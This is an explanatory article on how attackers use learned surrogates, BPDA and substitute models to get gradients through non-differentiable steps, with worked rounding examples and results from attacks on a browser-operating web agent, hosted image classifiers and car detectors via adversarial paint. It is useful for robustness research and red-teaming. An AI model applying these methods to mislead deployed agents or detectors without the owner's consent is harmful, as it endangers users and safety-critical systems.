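# Learned surrogate models in attacks on non-differentiable AI pipelines

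## What is a non-differentiable pipeline, and why would it slow an attacker down?

A machine learning model in everyday use is almost always part of a pipeline, a chain of steps from something in the world to an output or action. For example, a camera records light, a chip converts the sensor's readings into a color picture, software shrinks the picture, and a neural network labels it. People who attack such systems usually rely on the gradient, a calculation of how each small change in the input would change the output. Some steps, called non-differentiable, have no gradient, or no useful one, so an attacker can't use it to choose which changes to make. One way around this is to train a neural network, called a learned surrogate, to imitate the step and supply a usable gradient. This method is available both to hostile attackers and to red-teamers, who attack a system with its owner's consent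 to find and fix its weaknesses.

Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, write a program of this kind as a chain of functions:

$$s_1 = f_1(s_0),\quad s_2 = f_2(s_1),\quad \dots,\quad s_K = f_K(s_{K-1})$$

Here $s_0$ is the input, each $f_k$ is one step, and $s_K$ is the final output. Their example is an image that is cropped, rotated and normalized.

A web agent, in which a model operates a browser on a user's behalf, has a longer chain, described in *WebInject* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025). The browser turns the page's source code into raw pixel values. The monitor's color profile converts those values into the ones a screenshot records. The agent resizes the screenshot to fit the model, and the model reads it together with the user's request and a list of earlier actions. The model then writes the next action, such as a click at certain coordinates.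 *SnapGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks against these agents, adds a step in which software turns the written instruction into an operation on the screen. *WebInject* treats both the color mapping and the resizing as non-differentiable.

### Adversarial examples and gradients

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a model give a wrong output, or a specific output the attacker wants. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the usual formal definition. For a natural input $x$, an altered input $x'$ is an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and $D(x, x') \le \varepsilon$, where $D$ measures the difference between the two inputs and $\varepsilon$ is a small limit. For images, $D$ is often the largest change to any single pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ distance). The limit is meant to ensure that the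 correct answer stays the same. It suits some problems badly. For example, someone disguising malware can change the file a great deal, as long as the program still works.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces adversarial examples to work on spam filters in 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported them in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for a barely perceptible change that maximized a network's prediction error, and found that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data.

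*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses simple arithmetic to explain why such small changes can be enough. Suppose a model multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. With $n = 100{,}000$, $m = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the total rises by 100. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so the attacker needs the right sign for every value at once and cannot get them all by guessing.

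In a neural network, the gradient gives those signs. Let $L$ be the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists how fast $L$ changes with a slight change in each input value. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method takes a single step, from $x$ to $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.25$, this step raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

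Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each one as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $y$ for the correct label, $\alpha$ for the step size and $S$ for the set of allowed changes. The symbol $\Pi$ is the projection: if a step goes outside the allowed region, the projection brings the input back to the nearest allowed point. (The formula climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative, hence the name.) An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer reverses the sign and lowers the loss for that answer instead. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the runs ended at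 very similar loss values. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

### One broken link

PGD needs the gradient with respect to whatever the attacker can actually change. Someone attacking a web agent through a page controls the page, and has no direct hold on the array of numbers that reaches the model. The chain rule of calculus connects the two. Let $J_k$ be the table of derivatives for step $k$, which records how each of the step's outputs responds to each of its inputs. Then

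$$\nabla_{s_0} L = J_1^{\top} J_2^{\top} \cdots J_K^{\top}\, \nabla_{s_K} L$$

Software computes this product from right to left, starting at the output and passing the result back one step at a time. In neural networks, this is called backpropagation. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, 2015) surveys the broader family of methods for computing derivatives of functions written as computer programs.

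The product has one factor per step, so a single zero or undefined factor makes the whole product zero or undefined. If $J_3$ consists of zeros, the gradient is zero for everything before step 3, even if steps 1 and 2 are differentiable. If $J_3$ does not exist, the software has no gradient to pass back to those steps. The steps after step 3 keep their gradients. In the web agent, an attacker who knows the model can still compute which change to the resized screenshot would mislead it, but can't compute how to alter the page to produce that change.

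A differentiable step can also hinder an attacker. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) placed filters between the camera and the classifier, which sharply weakened attacks that ignored them. But a smoothing filter is differentiable, so an attacker can add it to the chain and let PGD account for it. Common attack software alters the network's own input by default, so users must add such steps themselves. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) faced this problem with a classifier for particle-accelerator equipment, and solved it by rewriting the preprocessing as an extra differentiable layer. Including the real step in the chain no longer works when the step is non-differentiable.

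### Three ways for a gradient to be missing

**Some steps have no derivative.** A derivative measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, so the input must be able to change by tiny amounts. A language model's tokenizer looks up pieces of text in a table and returns their numbers. No text lies a thousandth of the way from "cat" to "car", so the tokenizer has no derivative. NIST lists this discreteness among the main challenges in building adversarial examples for text. Calls to outside programs, such as a database lookup, often raise the same problem.

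**The derivative is zero almost everywhere.** Rounding to the nearest whole number returns 2 for every input between 1.5 and 2.5, so its derivative is 0 throughout that interval and doesn't exist at the jumps on either end. Suppose a system rounds its input $x$ and squares the result to get a score, and an attacker who starts at $x = 2.1$ wants a higher score. Rounding gives 2, so the score is 4. By the chain rule, the gradient is the slope of the square (4, at the value 2) times the slope of the rounding (0), which is 0. PGD then moves the input by $\alpha \times \mathrm{sgn}(0) = 0$, so it stays at 2.1 however many steps it takes. The score jumps to 9 just past 2.5, only a little more than 0.4 away, but the gradient at 2.1 doesn't reflect this.

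Saving an ordinary image file involves this step. Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, and so discard everything finer than 1/255 of the range. Choosing the top item from a list of scores is similar, because small changes to the scores have no effect until another item overtakes it. Language models do this when they pick the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). An attacker can sometimes avoid needing a derivative of the choice itself, as Wang and colleagues do by optimizing the probability that the model assigns to the action they want.

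**The derivative exists, but the attacker cannot get it.** A model behind a remote service is the clearest case, because its operator could compute the gradient at any time but the customer receives only an answer. Camera chips are less clear-cut. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (Phan, Mannan and Heide, 2021) studied the chips that turn raw sensor readings into color pictures, which are proprietary and whose inner workings are unknown to their users. The paper also describes these chips as non-differentiable, so publishing the design might not give an attacker a usable gradient either.

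Publishing a system's weights and code solves the problem of hidden derivatives but not the problem of rounding. A zero derivative is also easier to misread than a missing one, because differentiation software typically returns the zero for rounding without an error message. The attack then runs to completion and fails, which makes the system look robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that several published defenses appeared strong because their gradients were missing or misleading.

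### What the attacker can see

White-box access means full knowledge of a model, including its weights and gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses "gray-box" for partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights. NIST further divides black-box attacks by what the model returns. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the model's confidence in its answers, while in a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the final label.

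Few real attackers have full knowledge of a commercial system, but researchers assume it to test the worst case. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes white-box attacks, which rely on this knowledge, as a common way to find the upper bound of a system's vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues also argue from computer security, where designers assume that the enemy will learn how a defense works.

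These terms come from work on single models, and a pipeline can mix them, so it makes more sense to ask about access one step at a time. Wang and colleagues' attacker has the model's weights but cannot see the user's earlier actions or alter the screenshot. Having the weights is plausible, given how many models have open weights. Phan and colleagues' attacker has the classifier's gradients but can only run the camera chip.

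### A copy of one step or a copy of everything

Phan and colleagues' pipeline computes $g(h(x))$, where $h$ is a chip and $g$ is a classifier. They trained a network $\hat{h}$ as a surrogate for the chip, using the chip's inputs and outputs. They left the classifier unchanged and took gradients through $g(\hat{h}(x))$.

A substitute model imitates the whole target. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked an image classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online deep learning service, and could see only the labels it returned. They trained their own network on synthetic inputs and those labels, then computed adversarial examples against it. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of these examples. The misclassification rates for models hosted by Amazon and Google were 96.19% and 88.94%. The method depends on transferability, which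 Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) define in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* to mean that examples made to fool one model can also fool others.

Writers do not consistently distinguish between "substitute" and "surrogate", and NIST uses both for a copy of the whole model. To train a surrogate for a single step, the attacker must be able to run that step alone, or simulate it, and record its inputs and outputs. The attacker also needs gradients for the rest of the chain, but only the one step is approximated. Training a substitute for the whole model requires only the target's final outputs, but every gradient then comes from the copy, and the attacker must try the attack on the target to learn whether it carries over.

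### Ways around the step

Apart from ignoring the step, an attacker has four options:

- Write a differentiable approximation by hand, or borrow one, as Wang and colleagues did for the resizing of screenshots.
- Train a learned surrogate on the step's inputs and outputs, as they did for the monitor's color mapping.
- Estimate the gradient from queries, by nudging the input, running the real system and recording how its score moves.
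- Search without any gradient, by trying altered inputs and keeping those that come closer to the goal.

An attacker can also run the real step in the forward pass and use the approximation only to compute the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

The rounding example gives a rough idea of how much work each method takes. A hand-written approximation that treats rounding as "output equals input" has a slope of 1, so the chain rule gives $4 \times 1 = 4$, and five steps of 0.1 carry the input to 2.6 and the score to 9. Estimating the slope from queries with a nudge of 0.01 gives zero, because the score doesn't change until the nudge exceeds 0.4. Blind guessing within 0.6 of the starting point succeeds one time in six. If ten such inputs all had to cross their thresholds together, blind guessing would succeed about once in 60 million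 tries, although a search that could use the rise in score as each input crossed would need far fewer.

Carlini and colleagues reported in 2019 that white-box attacks on real image classifiers generally converged within 100 to 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks that needed more than 100,000 queries were not unusual. By 2025, NIST cited black-box techniques that typically needed fewer than 1,000 queries. That many queries take little effort when each is one call to a hosted model, but much more when each requires printing an object and photographing it.

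## How can an approximate stand-in supply usable gradients?

When a step in the pipeline has a zero or missing derivative, an attacker can use the derivative of a similar function in its place when applying the chain rule. The resulting gradient can still show which way to move the input, even though it isn't the pipeline's true gradient. Its usefulness depends on the substitute function's slopes, which can be very different from the original step's even when the outputs match closely.

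### Treating the step as the identity

The simplest stand-in is the identity function, the "output equals input" approximation from the rounding example. Researchers used it to train networks before anyone used it to attack them. Some networks contain units that output 1 when their input exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. These units are as flat as rounding, so backpropagation can't adjust the weights that come before them. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) describes a remedy that Geoffrey Hinton had proposed in a 2012 lecture, which is to run the threshold as usual but compute the gradient as if the unit were the identity. The paper named this the straight-through estimator. *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu and colleagues, 2019)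 traces the idea back to the perceptron, a single-layer network from the 1950s.

Bengio and colleagues tried the straight-through estimator on a network that labels handwritten digits, in which on-off units determine which parts of the network run for each image. The version trained with it had a test error of 1.39%, compared with 1.60% to 1.96% for the six other versions. The units switched on at random, with a probability that followed a smooth S-shaped curve. Multiplying the gradient by the slope of that curve matches the units' average behavior more closely, but it gave worse results.

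The estimator is biased, meaning its errors don't cancel out on average. It has the right sign with a single layer of units, but Bengio and colleagues note that this is no longer guaranteed when the gradient passes through more layers.

### Keeping the real step in the forward pass

BPDA, the method of Athalye and colleagues, applies the same idea to attacks. Their simplest case is a step $g$ that roughly preserves its input, such as a filter that removes noise from an image before a classifier $f$ labels it. Since $g(x) \approx x$, they treat the slope of $g$ as 1:

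$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker runs the real filter on the current image $\hat{x}$, computes the classifier's gradient at the filtered image, and uses that gradient to change $\hat{x}$.

Many steps produce something quite unlike their input, and the identity won't do for them. In the general form of BPDA, the attacker chooses any differentiable function $\hat{f}_k$ that behaves like the non-differentiable step $f_k$. If $\hat{J}_k$ is the table of derivatives of this stand-in, the chain rule from the previous section becomes

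$$\nabla_{s_0} L \approx J_1^{\top} \cdots J_{k-1}^{\top}\, \hat{J}_k^{\top}\, J_{k+1}^{\top} \cdots J_K^{\top}\, \nabla_{s_K} L$$

The stand-in changes only one factor in the exact gradient formula. The real step still runs in the forward pass, so the attacker computes all the later factors at values the system actually produces.

In the rounding example, the system rounds its input and squares the result. The attacker starts at 2.1, moves 0.1 at a time and wants a score above 5. If the identity replaces rounding in both the forward and backward passes, the computed score is $x^2$, which reaches 5.29 at $x = 2.3$. The attacker stops there, but the real system rounds 2.3 to 2 and returns a score of 4. If the identity replaces rounding only in the backward pass, the attacker sees that the score is still 4 and keeps going until the input passes 2.5 and the score jumps to 9.

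A trained stand-in can also mislead an attacker by wrongly assigning high scores to inputs unlike its training data, as Momeni, Uhlich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Locality-aware Surrogates for Gradient-based Black-box Optimization*. An optimizer that takes both scores and gradients from the stand-in then moves toward these errors. BPDA uses the stand-in only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues attacked published defenses, using it on both the forward and backward passes was completely ineffective against one defense and many times less effective than BPDA against another.

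Keeping the real step means the attacker must run it at every iteration. BPDA also often needs more iterations than gradient descent with exact gradients, because each update goes in a slightly wrong direction.

*Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) applies the same approach to scientific simulators that randomly choose which reaction happens next. The forward pass makes an exact choice of one reaction, while the backward pass differentiates a smooth blend of all the possible ones. A "temperature" setting controls the blend, and higher temperatures give smoother gradients but approximate the discrete choice less accurately. The gradients are biased, as in Bengio and colleagues' work, but they were effective in all the paper's applications.

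### Training a stand-in on recorded examples

If no ready-made function resembles the step, the attacker can train one. The attacker runs the step $F$ on inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, records the outputs, and adjusts the weights $\theta$ of a network $\hat{F}$ to make its outputs match:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\left(\hat{F}(x_i; \theta),\, F(x_i)\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between two outputs. For a step that turns one image into another, it could be the distance between the pixel values of the two output images.

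Replacing a step with a learned stand-in is a standard technique in engineering, where the step is often a slow simulation of a circuit, a chemical process or an optical device. Bouchet and Vidal (2025), in *Optimization by Directional Attacks*, describe a growing trend of replacing such simulators with trained networks that run orders of magnitude faster. They also use algorithms designed for adversarial attacks to find changes that improve a design. These attack steps were unreliable on their own, but combined with a search method that needs no gradients, they found good designs faster than standard searches did.

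The choice of training inputs matters because no network will match the step everywhere. Momeni and colleagues distinguish between training once on a fixed collection and retraining during the optimization. Retraining adds new examples close to the current input, where the optimization next needs accurate slopes. This requires fewer queries because the surrogate only has to be accurate along the optimization's path.

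Papernot and colleagues faced a similar choice with their substitute models, which imitated an entire classifier. They wanted examples that would reveal the target's decision boundary, the line between inputs that get different labels. Substitutes trained on the target's labels for random noise failed to learn, so they started with a small set of realistic inputs and trained a rough substitute on the target's labels for those. They used the substitute's gradients to move each input slightly in the direction that changed the substitute's output most, then asked the target to label the new points. Repeating this several times concentrated the queries where labels were likely to change.

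In one test, the researchers began with 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. After 6,400 labels from the target, the substitute classified only 67% of standard test digits correctly, while the target was about 95% accurate. Even so, up to 78.72% of the adversarial examples computed on the substitute also fooled the target.

### How wrong can the direction be?

Suppose $g$ is the true gradient of the loss and $d$ is the direction that the stand-in supplies. For a small step size $\alpha$, moving the input by $\alpha d$ changes the loss by about

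$$\alpha\, g \cdot d = \alpha\, \|g\|\,\|d\| \cos\phi$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the two directions. The loss rises whenever $\phi$ is less than 90 degrees. At 60 degrees, it rises half as much as it would for an equally long step along the true gradient, and at 80 degrees, about 17% as much.

A stand-in's gradient can be far more useful than a random direction, even if it matches the true gradient poorly. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and in a space that large, a random direction is almost exactly at right angles to the true gradient. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about $1/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 0.0026, in size. If the stand-in's gradient is 84 degrees off, the cosine is 0.1, so each small step gains roughly 40 times as much as a random step of the same length.

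The argument holds only for small steps, because the gradient itself changes as the input moves. If the gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, the rise in the loss is at least

$$\alpha\, g \cdot d - \tfrac{1}{2} M \alpha^2 \|d\|^2$$

A step of size $\alpha$ is sure to help when $\alpha < 2\|g\|\cos\phi \,/\, (M\|d\|)$. This limit shrinks to zero as the angle $\phi$ approaches 90 degrees, so a worse stand-in requires smaller steps and more of them.

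The version of PGD described earlier uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a stand-in gradient within 90 degrees of the true one no longer guarantees that a step raises the loss. For example, a stand-in gradient of $(10, 1, 1)$ is within 90 degrees of a true gradient of $(1, -2, -2)$, since their dot product is 6. But the signs of the stand-in's entries give the direction $(1, 1, 1)$, whose dot product with the true gradient is $-3$, so a step that way lowers the loss. A stand-in can still be useful if it gets some signs wrong. In the earlier example of a weighted sum with 100,000 inputs, getting every sign right raised the total by 100. A stand-in that gets 60% of the signs right still raises it by 20, provided its errors are unrelated to the size of the weights.

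Papernot and colleagues compared the gradient signs of their substitutes with those of a target they had trained themselves. Their statistic, which grows as two sets of signs become more closely related, was 596 for random signs and between 61,403 and 88,813 for the substitutes. Agreement was highest for pixels near the center of the image, where the digits are. Substitutes whose adversarial examples transferred less well had fewer pixels with frequent agreement.

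### What a staircase should be compared with

The angle test does not work for rounding and similar steps because their true gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the angle between a vector and zero is undefined. It is more useful to compare the surrogate's gradient with the gradient of a smoothed loss, which averages the original loss over small random changes to the input.

For rounding, this average equals the input. For example, if a uniform random number between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ is added to 2.1 before rounding, the result is 3 in 10% of cases and 2 in the rest, for an average of 2.1. The same holds for any input, so the smoothed step has a slope of exactly 1, which matches the slope of the identity stand-in.

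The stand-in doesn't have the correct slope for everything that follows. The smoothed score rises in a straight line from 4 to 9 between 2 and 3, so it equals $4 + 5(x - 2)$ and has a slope of 5. The straight-through estimate at 2.1 was 4. That estimate is biased, but it has the right sign, which is enough for the attacker in this example.

*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) interprets a smooth surrogate for an on-off unit's hard threshold as a description of random noise in that unit. The surrogate's gradient then approximates the true gradient of the noisy network, so choosing a surrogate means choosing how much to smooth the threshold and in what way.

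Yin and colleagues proved a related result for a small two-layer network with on-off units. The network's loss on any one input changes in jumps, but its average loss over an unlimited supply of random inputs is smooth. They compared the gradient of this average loss with the one from the straight-through method, using three stand-ins for the threshold: the identity, a function that is flat below zero and rises with a slope of 1 above it, and the same function with a flat top. In all three cases, the angle between the two gradients never exceeded 90 degrees.

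With the identity, the stand-in gradient also fails to shrink to zero near some minima of the loss, as it should. Training can head toward such a minimum, but the steps then carry the weights away again. Yin and colleagues observed this problem when they trained a 20-layer image classifier whose units could take only 16 values. Its accuracy was 54.16% with the identity, 86.59% with the second stand-in and 91.24% with the flat-topped one, which most resembles the real staircase. On a much smaller digit-recognition network, the three accuracies were within one percentage point of each other.

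These results concern training, where the final weights need to be good. An attacker can keep the best input found so far, so drifting away from a minimum does less harm. The proof also depends on random inputs and a two-layer network, and doesn't extend to an attack through a deep pipeline.

### Accurate outputs, wrong slopes

A surrogate with almost perfect outputs can still have useless slopes. Suppose the real step returns $x$, and the surrogate returns

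$$\hat{F}(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x)$$

The surrogate's output never differs from the true output by more than 0.01, but its slope is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which ranges from $-9$ to $11$, while the true slope is always 1. The surrogate's slope has the wrong sign at about 47% of inputs. An attacker who follows it in tiny steps gets stuck at the nearest crest of the ripple, since the crests are only about 0.006 apart. With larger steps, the direction is close to random.

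The result is quite different if the two functions swap roles, so that the real step has the ripple and the surrogate is the plain $x$. The surrogate's slope again has the wrong sign at 47% of inputs, yet it guides the attacker better than the exact gradient. Any move to the right of more than 0.02 raises the real output, since the ripple can offset at most 0.02 of the gain, whereas following the exact gradient would leave the attacker stuck on a crest. The attacker therefore needs a surrogate that captures the trend over the distance the attack will cover. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA can also be applied to differentiable steps to get a more useful gradient.

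Limiting how quickly the slopes can change rules out ripples like this one. If the gap between step and surrogate never exceeds $\delta$, and the slope of that gap changes at a rate of at most $M$, a classical inequality limits the error in the slope to $\sqrt{2\delta M}$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $M = 1$, that limit is about 0.14. For the ripple, $M$ is 10,000, so the limit is about 14, and the actual error is 10. Training a network to match outputs reduces $\delta$ at the recorded inputs but does not limit $M$.

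Researchers who optimize expensive functions therefore treat the two errors separately. Bian and Xie (2026), in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, use a standard definition of a good local model $m$ of a function $f$, which sets two conditions throughout a region of radius $\Delta$:

$$|f(x) - m(x)| \le \kappa_f \Delta^2, \qquad \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla m(x)\| \le \kappa_g \Delta$$

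The constants $\kappa_f$ and $\kappa_g$ stay the same as the region moves and shrinks. *Shape Derivative-Informed Neural Operators with Application to Risk-Averse Shape Optimization* (2026) warns that a mismatch in derivatives can create false local minima in the surrogate, even when the real problem is well behaved.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, measured how much this matters for attacks. They rebuilt a defense that puts each image through a random series of transformations, such as blurring, cropping and compression, before classifying it. One version used only the 21 differentiable transformations, so they could compare learned surrogates with exact gradients. The other used 26, some of them non-differentiable. The table shows the classifier's accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger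 attack. Without an attack, accuracy was about 87% and 88% for the two versions.

| Gradient used by the attack | 21 differentiable transformations | 26 transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 26.06% | not available |
| Learned surrogates for most transformations | 65.28% | 52.32% |
| Identity for all | 41.25% | 36.49% |
| Exact where possible, learned surrogates elsewhere | not applicable | 25.24% |

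The trained networks did worse than the identity, which treats each transformation as if it did nothing. Sitawarin and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Each output pixel of their surrogates could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the surrogates couldn't learn to imitate a crop, which moves pixels much farther. The researchers had trained the surrogates on untouched images but used them on images that other transformations had already altered. And because the attack multiplied the derivatives of several surrogates together, one bad surrogate could spoil the whole gradient. These faults are specific to the networks tested, so the experiment doesn't rule out better learned surrogates, but it shows that an attacker can't assume a learned surrogate will beat the identity.

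Papernot and colleagues concluded that a substitute's accuracy does not correlate strongly with how well its adversarial examples transfer to the target. In their traffic-sign test, examples from a substitute with 60.12% accuracy transferred as well as, or better than, those from substitutes with 71.42%. In their digit experiments, however, the published figures for nine network designs give a correlation of about 0.88 between accuracy and transfer rate. Similarity of design could explain this pattern at least as well as accuracy does. The best substitute had the same design as the target, and the three worst lacked the convolutional layers that suit networks to images. The other five had transfer rates between 61% and 66%, with no clear link to accuracy.

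### Training for slopes

Momeni and colleagues change the training goal. Instead of matching each output, their surrogate has to match the difference between the outputs for neighboring inputs $x$ and $x'$:

$$\left|\left(\hat{F}(x) - \hat{F}(x')\right) - \left(F(x) - F(x')\right)\right|$$

For close neighbors, this difference in output is nearly the slope times the distance, so the method trains the surrogate's slopes without needing the slope of the real step. It would expose the surrogate's ripple if the examples were close enough together. Between a crest and the next trough, 0.003 to the right, the real output rises by 0.003 while the surrogate's output falls by 0.017. For neighbors a full unit apart, the ripple would hardly show.

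They tested this on a simulated network of oscillators whose exact gradients they could compute. The new goal cut the relative error of the estimated gradients by more than 27% with seven inputs and 20% with ten. The better gradients also led to better solutions. After 200 rounds of optimization on the ten-input version, the remaining error was 0.131 with an ordinary surrogate, 0.081 with the new one and 0.048 with exact gradients. In an amplifier design task, 50 rounds with the new surrogate achieved more than 200 with the ordinary one.

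If some gradients of the real function are available, a surrogate can train on them directly. Bian and Xie did this with gradients they estimated by nudging each input. They used the surrogate to generate steps and kept a step only if it improved the real function's value enough. When they removed the gradients from the training objective, the share of steps they kept fell from 70.3% to 14.8%.

Bian and Xie compared two uses of the same surrogate on 117 test problems. Their basic method solved 67 to high accuracy. Letting the surrogate propose extra steps, subject to a check, raised this to 84, while replacing the method's own gradient with the surrogate's lowered it to 65. A stronger solver solved 88 problems without the surrogate and 86 with it. The drop from replacing the gradient doesn't necessarily count against BPDA, which also relies on a replaced gradient, because Bian and Xie's basic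 method already had a usable gradient, while an attacker who turns to BPDA usually starts with one that is zero or missing.

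## Can a neural network replace a 3D renderer in an attack on object detectors?

An object detector draws boxes around the things it recognizes in an image and gives each box a label and a confidence score. Several research teams have looked for paint patterns that stop detectors from recognizing cars. Testing every pattern on a real vehicle would be slow and expensive, so most of them work in CARLA, a driving simulator built on Unreal Engine 4. CARLA produces photorealistic pictures of a painted car, but it doesn't provide the gradient of the detector's score with respect to the paint. The first attempt to supply this gradient, in 2019, used a neural network to imitate the simulator and the detector together. Later attacks used the network to imitate less of this process, and they worked better.

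### From paint to a detection score

Let $\eta$ be the paint pattern and $t$ a scene, meaning a camera position, the lighting and the surroundings. The renderer $R$ turns both into a picture, and the detector $h$ returns scores, of which $C$ is the highest confidence for "car". Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *DTA*, write the attacker's goal in roughly this form:

$$\min_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[-\log\bigl(1 - C(h(R(t,\eta)))\bigr)\right]$$

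Averaging over scenes, a technique called expectation over transformation, favors patterns that work from many angles and in different light. To follow the gradient of this loss, the attacker needs the derivative of $R$ with respect to $\eta$.

Suryanto and colleagues describe ordinary rendering as non-differentiable, including the step that wraps a flat pattern around a 3D surface. But much of the difficulty lies in the software, because a game engine returns only the finished picture, without derivatives. A useful derivative mostly exists. If the car and camera stay still, a slight change in the paint slightly changes the color of the pixels that show it, apart from rounding to 8-bit values. This makes a renderer easier to imitate than a step whose output is constant almost everywhere.

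These studies report average precision (AP), which combines the share of cars that the detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A detection counts as correct only if the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least half of the area they cover together. A perfect detector scores 100%, and a lower score means a stronger attack.

### Imitating the simulator and the detector together

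In *CAMOU*, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a network to imitate both how the simulator applies a pattern to a car and how the detector responds to the resulting picture. They alternated between training this network and searching for the pattern with the lowest predicted detection score. This resembles the retraining that Momeni and colleagues recommend, because new training examples can come from the region the search has reached.

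The network approximates the whole pipeline from the pattern to the score, so it is closer to a substitute model than to a surrogate for one step. An attacker who has the detector's weights therefore gives up exact gradients through the detector by using the network.

In 2020, Tong Wu and colleagues attacked detectors in CARLA without using gradients. They used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates from each round and combines or alters them to make new ones. They then enlarged the resulting pattern and repeated it over the whole car.

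Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *ACTIVE*, later re-ran both attacks in CARLA. Averaging their results for four detectors gives an AP of 91% for a car with normal paint, 73% for a random pattern, 64% for CAMOU's and 63% for the genetic algorithm's. A "naive" camouflage pattern, included to see how detectors handle arbitrary textures, scored 61%. In this test, the trained network did no better than a search without gradients, and neither beat a pattern that nobody had optimized. The team was comparing older methods with its own, so it had less reason to make the older ones work as well as possible. Zhang and colleagues had reported that their pattern hid vehicles in many test cases and also worked in other environments, on other vehicles and against other detectors.

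### Imitating only the renderer

DTA, the 2022 attack, keeps the real detector in the chain, with its exact gradients, and trains a network to replace the renderer. The network's input is a CARLA picture of the car in one flat color. From this, it works out how the scene's light and shadow affect each pixel, and then applies the same effects to a new pattern. For any one scene, the calculation reduces to

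$$\hat{R}(t,\eta) = a_t \odot \eta_t + b_t$$

where $\eta_t$ is the pattern as projected onto the car from that camera position, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The maps $a_t$ and $b_t$ come from the network and don't depend on the pattern. (DTA uses four maps, but a series of additions, subtractions and multiplications by fixed maps always simplifies to this form.)

This design largely avoids the problem of accurate outputs with wrong slopes. The slope at each pixel is $a_t$, which is the same for every paint color, so it can't fluctuate as the paint changes. It should be large where the car is brightly lit and small in deep shadow. The same property lets the researchers train on flat colors alone and then use the network for patterns. They photographed a simulated Toyota at 75 locations, from eight angles, in 50 colors each. However, the design doesn't let paint on one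 part of the car affect another part, so the network can't reproduce colored light bouncing from one panel to the next.

The table gives AP in CARLA for patterns optimized against each of two detectors.

| Pattern | EfficientDet-D0 | YOLOv4 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 98% | 99% |
| Random | 62% | 89% |
| CAMOU | 53% | 81% |
| Genetic algorithm | 46% | 77% |
| DTA | 34% | 76% |

DTA beat the genetic algorithm by 12 percentage points against EfficientDet-D0, but by only one point against YOLOv4. When Suryanto and colleagues put the EfficientDet patterns on a different car and tested three other detectors, the detectors scored 8 to 15 points lower under DTA than under either older attack. Gradients through the learned renderer helped in every comparison, but the benefit varied widely.

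### Does the attack survive outside the stand-in?

Some programs, called differentiable renderers, compute both a picture of a 3D model and the picture's derivatives. An attacker who uses one doesn't need to train a surrogate. Two attacks, DAS (2021) and FCA (2022), used Neural 3D Mesh Renderer, then pasted the resulting car onto a CARLA background. According to Suryanto and colleagues, this approach can't properly show shadows on the car, reflections or a transparent windshield.

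The ACTIVE paper tested how much these omissions matter. It measured the AP of YOLOv3, the detector all the patterns targeted, first on images from each attack's own renderer and then on images rendered fully in Unreal Engine. The AP for a car with normal paint was 99.6%.

| Attack | Renderer used to optimize the pattern | AP in that renderer | AP in Unreal Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Mesh renderer | 88.6% | 96.1% |
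| FCA | Mesh renderer | 52.1% | 92.3% |
| DTA | Learned network | 16.9% | 42.0% |
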